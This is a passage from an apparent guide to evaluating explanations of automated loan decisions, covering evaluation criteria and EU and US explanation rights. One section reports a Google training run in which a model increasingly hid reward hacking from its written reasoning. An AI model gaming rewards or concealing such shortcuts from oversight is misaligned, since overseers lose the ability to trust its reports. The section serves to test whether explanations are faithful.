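A regulator could stop banks from switching explanation methods to suit a case by requiring them all to use the same method, with the same settings and reference group. But the explanation would still depend on the model, which the bank chooses. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that made the same prediction 94 percent of the time, and their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for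 another of similar accuracy. A fixed method is still worth having, because a bank could then influence its explanations only by choosing its whole model with them in mind, before it knew who would complain.

Another reply is to let an outside examiner check the explanations, which would require sending test cases to the model and seeing the decision and explanation for each. Bordt and colleagues answer that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. They are right about discrimination. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the model would have approved a woman had she been a man. An examiner could resubmit her file with only the sex changed and see the decision reverse, whatever the bank's letter contained. With enough files, the examiner could also compare how often the model wrongly refuses women and men, which would help to catch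 a model that relies on stand-ins for sex.

Bordt and colleagues go too far, however, when they call explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. Such tests show how the model treats groups of people. An applicant cannot learn from them which entry in her file is wrong or how much debt to repay. An examiner can also make some explanations more trustworthy. If the bank tells an applicant that $200 more income would have led to approval, the examiner can run the model with $200 more. That check would catch a false counterfactual, though it could not show that the bank had picked the most useful one.

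Examiners can do more if they also have the source code and training data, but Bordt and colleagues warn that such an examination takes a lot of staff and money. Fully reconstructing a system built by a large team may be nearly impossible. An evaluator should therefore find out whether anyone has paid for an audit before counting the possibility of one in the bank's favour.

The last reply is to use a model that people can read directly. On the German Credit data, a boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees and is hard to read, was 76 percent accurate. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability, reached 74 percent. Losing two percentage points of accuracy may be reasonable if a debt adviser can then recalculate the score by hand, although the gap could be larger on other data. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism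 not to apply to readable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where interests were opposed. The bank would still choose the inputs and could leave the awkward ones out of its letter.

For an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, a post-hoc explanation should not count as enough unless someone independent has also tested the decisions. It can be enough for an applicant who wants to reapply, if someone has checked it against the model.

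### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose a court case. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third received none.

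The explanations made people less inclined to appeal. On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Explanations also raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Even the lowest average for intention to appeal was above the middle of the scale. Participants were also imagining the case and had nothing at stake.

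The researchers present these results as good news for courts that use AI. Fewer appeals save a court time, and greater trust helps people accept its authority. Whether litigants benefit depends on whether the rulings were right. Someone with a sound ruling against them avoids the cost of a hopeless appeal, but someone with a wrong ruling loses the chance to correct it, and the announced scores do not distinguish between the two.

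Another reason for caution is that the researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust to participants' sense that the court respected them. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, an article on the right to an explanation in court, identifies two benefits of letting people contest a ruling, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. An explanation could make litigants feel respected and still leave them unable to spot an error. A courteous explanation with no useful content might produce similar scores, though the researchers did not report testing one.

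The central finding of the Nuffield Foundation's literature review, *AI and justice* (2026), is that researchers who evaluate AI in the justice system have often neglected what matters to the people the system serves. They have covered efficiency and task performance well, but not fairness, comprehension or lived experience.

A better version of the Dublin experiment would give some participants a ruling that contains an error. A good explanation should make those participants more likely to appeal and the others less likely. A bank can test its refusal letters the same way by planting a mistake in some practice files, such as listing a repaid debt as unpaid, and counting how many readers notice. If the bank only knows that complaints fell after it introduced a new letter, it can't tell whether the letter is clearer or just more soothing.

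### Providers who lack the evidence

Bordt and colleagues treat the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it as one party, reasoning that their interests usually align. When a bank buys its model from a vendor, the two may have different interests and certainly have different information.

*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on European case law, describes how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explained why it could not. The case went on to the EU's highest court, which in 2025 confirmed her right to an explanation and ruled that a firm claiming trade secrecy must let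 a court or supervisory authority weigh the claim.

A bank that buys a risk score can be in the phone company's position. Its loan officer can tell an applicant that the score was 24 and the limit was 20, but doesn't know why the score was 24. If the vendor lets the bank run test cases, the bank can at least produce counterfactuals. If not, its data scientists may be tempted to build an imitation of the vendor's model and explain that. The bank's letter to the applicant would then describe the imitation, which may produce the same refusals as the vendor's model but rely on different factors.

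Splitting the work also gives each side someone else to blame. The bank can say that the vendor produced the score, and the vendor can say that the bank made the decision. Both are true, and the applicant is left without an explanation. So the evaluator should record who holds each piece of evidence:

- The bank should know what data it sent, why it set the limit at 20 percent, and whether the officer could have overruled the score.
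- The vendor should know which inputs the model used, what data trained it, and which version was running on the day of the refusal.

If the vendor built its product on a third company's model, the evaluator has to repeat the exercise for that company. Balayn and colleagues' interviews suggest that asking the bank what it needs from the vendor will not be enough, since several people who deployed AI systems did not know which harms to ask about. The bank can best fix this before the purchase, by making access to test cases and stored model versions a condition of the contract. A bank that has already bought the system without these terms should tell applicants which parts of the decision it cannot explain. An incomplete letter is more useful than a fluent one that nobody at the bank could defend, because the applicant learns where to send the next question.

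### AI systems that explain themselves

A bank might also have a large language model read loan files and recommend decisions. Such a model can produce its own explanation. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and any of them will give reasons afterwards if asked. These accounts are easy to read and often mention the right facts. But the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they are not a record of the calculation behind the recommendation.

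Training can make a model's explanation misleading even if the model has no interests of its own, because it rewards some texts and discourages others. The newest evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any model it released, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

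Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while language about hacking in its written reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure caused it to leave more of them unmentioned.

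It was one small run, so the percentages will not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is a concern for any bank that adjusts a language model's explanations. If the bank penalises the model whenever it cites an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal, the model may learn to stop using postcodes, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. The bank's staff would see the same postcode-free explanations in both cases. When the run began, the model was already failing to mention roughly one hack in nine (11.2 percent).

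Models also differ in how much control they have over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model then current. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with more control over its written reasoning is at least more capable of leaving something out, so an evaluator needs measurements for the model and version that the bank uses.

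The vendor may also decide how much of a model's reasoning users see. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google stopped showing developers the raw reasoning of its Gemini models. Developers had used it to find where an answer went wrong, and some called its removal a "massive regression" on Google's own forum. Bordt and colleagues give debugging as a standard example of a cooperative setting, but here the vendor and the developers wanted different things.

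A model's explanation of its own recommendation may be wrong, so it is best treated as a suggestion of what to check, such as whether the recommendation changes when someone removes the fact that the model cited. The bank should not send the explanation to an applicant as the reason for a refusal until someone has done that kind of faithfulness test.

### Questions to ask any provider

The evaluator can ask a bank, a vendor or an in-house team the following questions, and should request documents along with the answers.

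- Who chose the explanation method, its settings and any reference group, and did they choose before or after seeing the cases?
- What do two or three other reasonable methods give for the same case? If the applicant would act differently on them, why did you pick this one?
- What would it cost you if this explanation revealed a fault in the system?
- What have you left out, including the reasons for the threshold, and who decided to leave it out?
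- Do you hold the model that made this decision, in the version that made it, or only its output? If you hold only the output, who can answer for the rest, and does your contract oblige them to?
- Who outside your organisation can send test cases to the model, and when did they last do so?
- How would you find out whether the people who did not complain had good grounds to?
- If an AI system wrote the explanation, did anyone train it on how its reasoning should read, and have you seen the full text or an edited version?

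## Turning the purpose and use case into criteria

A bank that knows who wants an explanation and who will provide it still has to decide what to test. The evaluator needs a short list of qualities, ranked by importance, to judge which of two letters is better and say why. "The applicant should get a good explanation" is too vague a criterion, because any letter could meet it.

Evaluators can derive criteria by writing down what the seeker wants to be able to do, working out what they would have to understand to do it, and choosing the qualities of an explanation that this understanding depends on. The use case then changes the order of these qualities. Many evaluators skip these steps and measure whatever is usual. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and noted that most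 papers measure understanding, trust and performance. They knew of only one earlier attempt to say which qualities matter in which context.

### What the explanation is for

Martens and colleagues list five purposes, which look like this in the loan case:

- **Acceptance:** loan officers use the score instead of ignoring it.
- **Justification:** the officer can give the applicant a reason for the refusal.
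- **Catching errors:** the officer notices that a score rests on a debt the applicant has repaid, in time to correct it.
- **Improving the model:** the developer discovers that the training data includes too few self-employed people.
- **Learning:** over the years, the bank's staff learn more about lending and about how their models work.

Acceptance and justification need rewording before anyone tests them, because a convincing but false explanation could achieve both. A safer aim than acceptance is appropriate reliance, meaning officers follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The list also omits the refused applicant's aim, which is usually to get a loan next time.

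*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) identifies five purposes for explanations and defines a result to measure for each. The purposes are improving the model, extracting knowledge, calibrating reliance, recommending actions and increasing engagement. For model improvement, the result is how well the improved model performs. For knowledge extraction, it is how well people do a task on their own after learning from the explanation.

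For recommended actions, with loan refusals as the standard example, the result has two parts: whether the person follows the advice (1 if they do, 0 if not) and how much they would benefit from following it. Kenny and colleagues multiply the two for each person and then average the products. Suppose a letter advises 100 refused applicants to pay off $2,000 of debt. Fifty of them do, and the payment would lead to approval for 50 of the 100. The letter has helped half of its readers if these are the same 50 people, but nobody if they are different people. A bank that measured the two parts separately would see 50 percent for each in both cases.

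Kenny and colleagues add that such a score means little until the evaluator compares it with scores for other explanations and for no explanation.

A purpose is specific enough when it names a person, an action and a result, such as "the applicant chooses a change that gets the next application approved". The technical specification on explainability from ISO (2025), the international standards body, also starts from stakeholders' objectives and describes methods for achieving them.

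### Why understanding comes in between

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) lists 29 things that people might want from AI systems, such as fairness, usability and legal compliance. The list comes from more than 100 publications, most of which claimed, without testing this, that explanations would help to achieve these things.

Langer and colleagues propose a model in which an explanation gives someone information, the information changes what they understand, and the new understanding affects whether their wish is satisfied. Either of the last two steps can fail. An officer may understand a chart on a quiet morning but misread it when there is a queue at the desk. An applicant may understand that a bankruptcy four years ago led to the refusal and still have no way to get a loan. More understanding can even work against a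 wish. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it.

An evaluator therefore has to test both whether people understand the explanation and whether that understanding helps them get what they wanted. If a bank tests only understanding, it could approve a loan refusal letter that applicants can repeat back but cannot use. Testing only whether applicants later get a loan can also mislead the bank, since someone who succeeds on the second attempt may have had a pay rise. Using both tests helps the bank decide what to change. It should rewrite the letter if applicants misunderstood it, but those who understood it and were still refused need different information, or something that no explanation can provide.

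Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a wish is satisfied and having it satisfied. If the validator wants to know whether the model is fair, an explanation showing that it treats some neighbourhoods unfairly gives the validator that knowledge. The explanation should not be marked down because the model remains unfair until someone changes it.

### Twelve criteria

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the one earlier attempt to rank qualities by context, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. They compiled 12 criteria from the research literature, relying mainly on two existing lists.

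| Criterion | What it requires of the explanation | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It is true to how the system produced the output | It cites debt only if debt affected the score |
| Completeness | It covers everything the system used, or applies to many outputs | It includes the inputs with small effects |
| Stability | It stays consistent for similar cases | Two applicants with nearly identical files get similar reasons |
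| Compactness | It gives only necessary information | It has three reasons, not a hundred |
| Uncertainty | It conveys how confident the system is | It shows that the true risk could easily be below 20 percent |
| Interactivity | It can answer follow-up questions | The officer can ask about a smaller loan |
| Translucence | It is open about its own limits | It warns that the advice assumes a steady income |
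| Comprehensibility | It is easy to understand | The applicant follows it on one reading |
| Actionability | It helps the person decide what to do next | It names a debt that the applicant could pay off |
| Coherence | It fits what the person already knows about the subject | More debt means more risk, as the officer expects |
| Novelty | It tells the person something new or surprising | The officer learns of a warning sign that nobody had noticed |
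| Personalisation | It suits the person's needs and preferences | The applicant can choose a shorter version |

These 12 criteria are qualities of an explanation, which Liao and colleagues keep separate from the results of using it, such as how many bugs a developer finds. Some conflict. A complete explanation is rarely compact, and if the model behaves oddly, a faithful explanation won't be coherent. No explanation can do well on all 12, so the evaluator has to choose among them.

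### What experts and crowd workers considered important

Liao and colleagues ran two surveys to find out how the choice of criteria depends on the situation. They described six contexts in which someone might want an explanation and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important each criterion is in each context.

The first survey had 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each considered one of five systems, used for investment advice, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. The second survey had 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They first had to pass a short training exercise on what the criteria meant. They considered only the investment system and skipped model improvement, because few had experience with it.

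The table combines the two surveys, except for model improvement. For each context, it lists the top-rated criterion and any others whose ratings were not clearly lower.

| Context | What the seeker is doing | Most important criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Finding and fixing faults in the model | Faithfulness, stability |
| Capability assessment | Deciding whether and how to use the system | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness, stability, personalisation |
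| Decision support | Deciding a case with the system's help | Uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness, comprehensibility, interactivity, actionability |
| Adapting control | Adjusting how the system works with one's own data | Translucence, uncertainty, faithfulness, interactivity, stability |
| Domain learning | Learning about the subject from the system | Stability, faithfulness, comprehensibility, translucence, completeness, uncertainty, interactivity |
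| Model auditing | Checking the system, for example for legal compliance | Faithfulness |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating across all contexts, at 4.31, followed by translucence at 4.27 and uncertainty at 4.20. Novelty came last at 2.93, below compactness and coherence. Few explanation methods provide information about translucence or uncertainty, despite their high ratings.

The rating for completeness depended heavily on context. Completeness ranked third for auditing, at 4.28, but tenth for decision support, at 3.34. One participant explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, which is seldom necessary when deciding a single case. Comprehensibility tied for first for capability assessment but ranked eighth for adapting control. Another participant pointed out that users adapting control have time to stop and think.

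The experts and crowd workers disagreed most clearly about personalisation, which the crowd workers rated 4.09 for adapting control and the experts rated 2.94. For decision support, the experts ranked interactivity first (4.29), while the crowd workers ranked it seventh (3.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation without being asked, whereas experts may have been influenced by their field's enthusiasm for interactive explanations. If a bank lets its data scientists choose the criteria, it could easily build a question-and-answer tool for applicants who would have preferred a clear letter.

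All of these ratings are opinions. Nobody in either survey used an explanation to fix a model or decide a case, and Liao and colleagues caution that people may behave differently from their answers. For example, both groups rated compactness low, despite the preference for simple explanations that Miller, Howe and Sonenberg reported. The samples were also small. The type of system made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but with only about seven experts per system, the survey could have missed a real difference between loans and medicine.

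Liao and colleagues deliberately left out contesting a decision, which is the biggest gap for a bank. The crowd workers also answered as investors choosing whether to take a system's advice, not as people a system had turned down. No row fits the applicant, though the decision-support row is a reasonable starting point for the loan officer.

### Minimum standards before rankings

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score an explanation on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's importance rating in the relevant context, and add up the results. But most of the weights are fairly close together, so a strength in one area can offset a serious weakness in another in the total.

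Suppose a validator is auditing the credit model and compares two explanations on two criteria, faithfulness (weight 4.66) and comprehensibility (weight 3.60). A simple summary scores 0.4 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.9 for comprehensibility, for a weighted total of 5.10. A technical report scores 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 4.81. The summary ranks higher, even though it often misrepresents the model and the purpose is an audit.

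It is better to set a minimum for each criterion that an explanation must meet to serve its purpose, and to rank only the explanations that pass. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends a similar sequence to save money. Evaluators first check consistency, plausibility and fidelity on data they already have, then run studies with people only on the explanations that do well. The framework sets no pass marks, so the bank would have to choose its own. The bank should also drop the plausibility check when the explanation is for a developer, who needs to see implausible explanations.

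### What the Dagstuhl seminar added

Researchers at a spring 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, started from Liao and colleagues' criteria. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that the group found the list too technical. It left out trust, reliance, mental effort and the joint performance of person and system, among other things. Some of these are results of using an explanation, which Liao and colleagues had deliberately excluded, so the group's additions are easy to combine with the original list. The group then worked out what to measure for two purposes.

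For model improvement, the main measure is how well the model performs after someone has worked on it. Stumpf and colleagues warn that comparing its performance before and after this work is not enough, because a competent developer would probably have improved it anyway. If the share of correct predictions rises from 80 to 85 percent with explanations and from 80 to 84 percent without them, the explanations account for one percentage point of the improvement. In the seminar's example, medical experts correct a model that classifies tumour images. One group works without explanations, and each of the other groups gets a different type. The model is wrong on only 3 of the 20 images, because more mistakes might lead the experts to stop trusting it.

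Studies do not always include a group without explanations. In one that Kenny and colleagues describe, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data, each using one of three dashboards. The dashboard that explained both the data and the model led to the most accurate retrained model. All three groups had explanations, so the result does not show how well the professionals would have done without any.

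For auditing, the seminar chose understanding, fidelity (its term for faithfulness), stability and coverage (how many cases the explanations account for). It ruled out reliance and joint performance. A validator doesn't use the score to decide loans, so it doesn't matter whether the explanation would lead them to follow it. The seminar also listed the auditor's trust in the system, which is a doubtful choice, because a good explanation may reveal discrimination, and the validator should then trust the model less.

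The seminar and the surveys largely agree. Both rank faithfulness and stability near the top for model improvement, and both identify faithful explanations with wide coverage as important for auditing. This agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the seminar began with Liao and colleagues' work and also relied on expert judgement. Stumpf and colleagues add that explanations cannot settle every audit question. For example, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so some evidence about fairness is always missing.

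### How the use case changes the order

The same purpose can call for different criteria in different circumstances. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked members of the public what they wanted from explanations of AI-assisted decisions. ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affected their answers: the domain, the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that it also mattered whether people could change the factors behind the decision. The ICO's guidance has been under review since UK data law changed in June 2025 (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*), but the findings about what people want do not depend on the law.

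**Stakes.** Langer and colleagues expect people to need more understanding when money, relationships, moral rights or legal rights are at risk. A mortgage refusal can involve at least two of these. The bank should therefore set a higher minimum for faithfulness than it would for a small overdraft, and do more to show how uncertain the estimate is.

People understand less of the same explanation when they are under time pressure. For an officer with four minutes per file, comprehensibility and compactness should rank higher, and completeness and interactivity lower. Compactness should rank higher than it did in the surveys, because people filling in a questionnaire are not as rushed as the officer. When the same officer has a whole afternoon to review a complaint, the criteria can return to their original order.

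Actionability is one of the most important criteria if the applicant can do something about the reasons for a bank's refusal. If the main reason is an old bankruptcy, the only useful actions may be to wait, apply elsewhere or complain, and the letter has to support one of those. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a study with 14 participants in medicine and education, argues that evaluators should connect the information in an explanation to the actions people take with it. A bank can do this by trying to match each item in its letter to an action. It can then consider removing items that have no match, unless the applicant needs them to judge whether the decision was fair.

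Applicants who got what they wanted may need little explanation. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations affected how fair people considered a result only when they had not expected it.

Explanations can compromise the privacy of people whose records trained the model. Showing a loan officer five similar past borrowers may be acceptable, because the officer can already see customer files, but an applicant shown the same comparison could recognise a neighbour. Interactive explanations increase this risk. Martens and colleagues describe a hospital technician who repeatedly requests explanations for the same patient, combines them with public facts, and works out that the patient is a colleague with a high genetic risk. Someone who can ask enough questions may also be able to reconstruct the model. Interactivity can therefore rank high for the bank's own developer and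 still be too risky to offer to the public.

### Checking the list against seven faults

Martens and colleagues also describe seven faults that make explanations harmful. An evaluator can check which criterion on the list would detect each one.

| Fault | Example from a refusal letter | Criterion that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | It blames a short credit history that hardly affected the score | Faithfulness |
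| Irrelevant | The applicant asks what to change and learns how accurate the model is | Actionability |
| Unstable | Printing the letter again changes the main reason | Stability, if it includes repeat runs |
| Incoherent | It calls a high income a risk and does not say why | Comprehensibility or coherence |
| Revealing | It describes a past borrower in recognisable detail | None of the 12 |
| Unnecessary | The bank sends pages of reasons to people it has approved | None of the 12 |
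| Cherry-picked | It mentions debt and leaves out postcode | Completeness, partly |

Liao and colleagues' definition of stability covers only similar cases, so the evaluator should also have the software explain the same case twice.

The check also shows that Liao and colleagues' criteria all assume that someone needs an explanation and that it is safe to give one, so the evaluator also has to ask whether each assumption is true. Privacy works best as a minimum standard, because even a clear explanation is unacceptable if it exposes another customer's data. Whether to explain at all depends partly on cost. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that explains to customers why it did not flag their transactions as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend a million dollars a day on explanations that nobody wants.

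Cherry-picking is the hardest fault to catch, because a short letter has to omit something. Requiring completeness would only bring back the list of a hundred inputs. A more practical test is whether the omitted information would have changed what the applicant did next. By this test, the letter can leave out an input that moved the estimate by a tenth of a point, but not postcode if knowing about it might have led the applicant to complain of discrimination.

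### One credit model, two lists

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed applicant earns $3,000 a month but has no payslips. The bank's software records the missing income as zero, the model estimates her risk at 24 percent, and the bank refuses her. The developer wants to know why the model performs badly for self-employed people, while the applicant wants to know what to do before she reapplies.

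The developer's list starts with faithfulness, because a false lead could waste a week of work. Stability is next, since reasons that change from one run to another would hide any pattern, and then completeness, because the fault could be in any input and affect hundreds of files. Comprehensibility matters less because the developer has training and time. Coherence should not be on the list, because the developer is looking for model behavior that doesn't make sense. The bank can test the explanations by comparing how much the model improves for self-employed applicants when developers have them and when they do not.

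Faithfulness is a minimum for the applicant too, but in the narrower sense that following the advice must lower her estimated risk to 20 percent or below. Actionability is the next most important criterion, followed by comprehensibility. Translucence comes next, because she needs to know whether the advice will still hold in six months. The bank can test the advice by checking whether applicants like her follow it and whether doing so gets them approved.

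A chart of SHAP values for 400 self-employed applicants would suit the developer well. It would show that income raises the estimated risk in nearly every file and that the recorded income is always zero. The applicant could do little with this chart, and it would expose other people's data.

She might instead get a counterfactual: "With an income of $2,500 a month, you would have been approved." This is true to the model, short and easy to understand, and seems to tell her what to do, but she already earns more than that. She may conclude that the bank doesn't count self-employed income and give up. If the letter also said "We recorded your income as $0", she could send in her tax return to correct this.

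The top criteria on her list might not have caught this. An evaluator who asked what she might do next would have thought of correcting a mistake as well as changing her finances, and would have required the letter to show the data behind its main reasons.

Her list would change again if she suspected the bank was discriminating against her. A full account of what the model used would then matter much more than advice on how to get approved, and cherry-picking would become the most serious fault to check for.

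## Checking what the law requires for each recipient

A bank's explanations must meet a legal minimum, even if its applicants would be happy with less. That minimum depends on the recipient. A refused applicant can demand reasons, a bank can demand usable instructions from the company that sold it the model, and a supervisor can demand evidence about the model as a whole. An evaluator can collect the evidence that a court or regulator would ask for, but cannot rule on whether the bank has complied.

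### The refused applicant in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask organisations how they use personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to automated decision-making can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

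A bank that employs a loan officer may still fall under this rule. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, as SmarterArticles explains. An evaluator should therefore check how often officers overrule the score. If they overruled it in two of 5,000 files, the bank will struggle to argue that its staff make the decisions.

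The leading ruling on what "meaningful information" means is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). It concerns CK, a customer of an Austrian phone company. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the phone company had turned her down because of Dun & Bradstreet's credit assessment.

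CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

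The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the company used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The company must meet these requirements even if its model is complicated.

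The judges derived these requirements from the explanation's purpose. People need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to contest it effectively, which is their right under the GDPR. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had given her.

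For the bank's refusal letter, the ruling suggests four checks:

- The reasons match what the model did, in the version that refused the applicant.
- The applicant can tell which of their data the bank used and how it affected the result.
- People without technical training can follow the letter.
- After reading it, they can name something in the decision that they might dispute.

The CJEU treated checking the data as a separate matter. Article 15 also entitles people to see their personal data and check that it is correct. The self-employed applicant whose income the bank recorded as zero could therefore receive a letter with a legally adequate counterfactual, yet not find the mistake until she requested her file.

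### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Protecting secrets should not leave the applicant with nothing.

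A company that would lose by explaining itself should not judge its own secrecy claim. An evaluator can ask what happened the last time the vendor refused to disclose something. If the bank only told the applicant that the information was confidential, it skipped the step the CJEU requires. The evaluator should also check that the bank's contract obliges the vendor to hand over the information when an authority asks for it.

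### Rights under credit law and the AI Act

Borrowers in the EU have also had rights under the revised Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review. Member states had to write these rights into national law, so the evaluator needs the national text as well as the directive.

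*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that this right is easier to use than the GDPR's, because automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. For an ordinary consumer loan, a bank can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer made the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a third right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as a system for assessing creditworthiness or choosing job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision.

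Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive provides that right. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive excludes mortgages, so a mortgage applicant refused by an officer who took a credit score into account may still need Article 86. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the AI Act and the GDPR, also concludes that Article 86 adds to the protection people already had.

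The main elements of a decision include more than the model's calculation. In the loan case, they would reasonably include the 20 percent limit and whether the officer could have made an exception. To test an Article 86 explanation, an evaluator can ask readers what the AI system did, what a person did, and what determined the result.

### The organisation that uses the system

Article 13 of the AI Act covers a different recipient, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must describe any features that help explain the output.

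These instructions could satisfy Article 13 even if they are useless to an applicant, who has no right to them under that article. The evaluator should test them on the bank's staff. Using only the vendor's documents, a loan officer should be able to say what a score of 24 means, name a type of applicant for whom it is unreliable, and know when to disregard it. If the officer has to ask the vendor for any of this, the instructions are probably incomplete.

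### How the 2026 changes affect Articles 13 and 86

In July 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those in Article 13. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, moves the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of the uses affected, as the National Law Review notes.

The amended timetable does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. So on a plain reading, people have been able to use Article 86 since that date.

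The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Also, if a system is in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems generally apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank that keeps its old model unchanged might therefore never have to comply with either article.

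Treating Article 86 as already in force would be prudent where no other explanation right applies. Describing the AI system's role takes a paragraph in a letter, which is much less of a burden than losing the argument in court. The GDPR could also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and these were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The evaluator should record the date of every legal text used.

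### Refused applicants in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to get the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the main reasons and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, but it does not require the lender to explain the model's logic.

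The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, so the evaluator can test them for faithfulness. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Stating "length of residence" can be enough, even though it doesn't tell the applicant whether another year at the same address would help.

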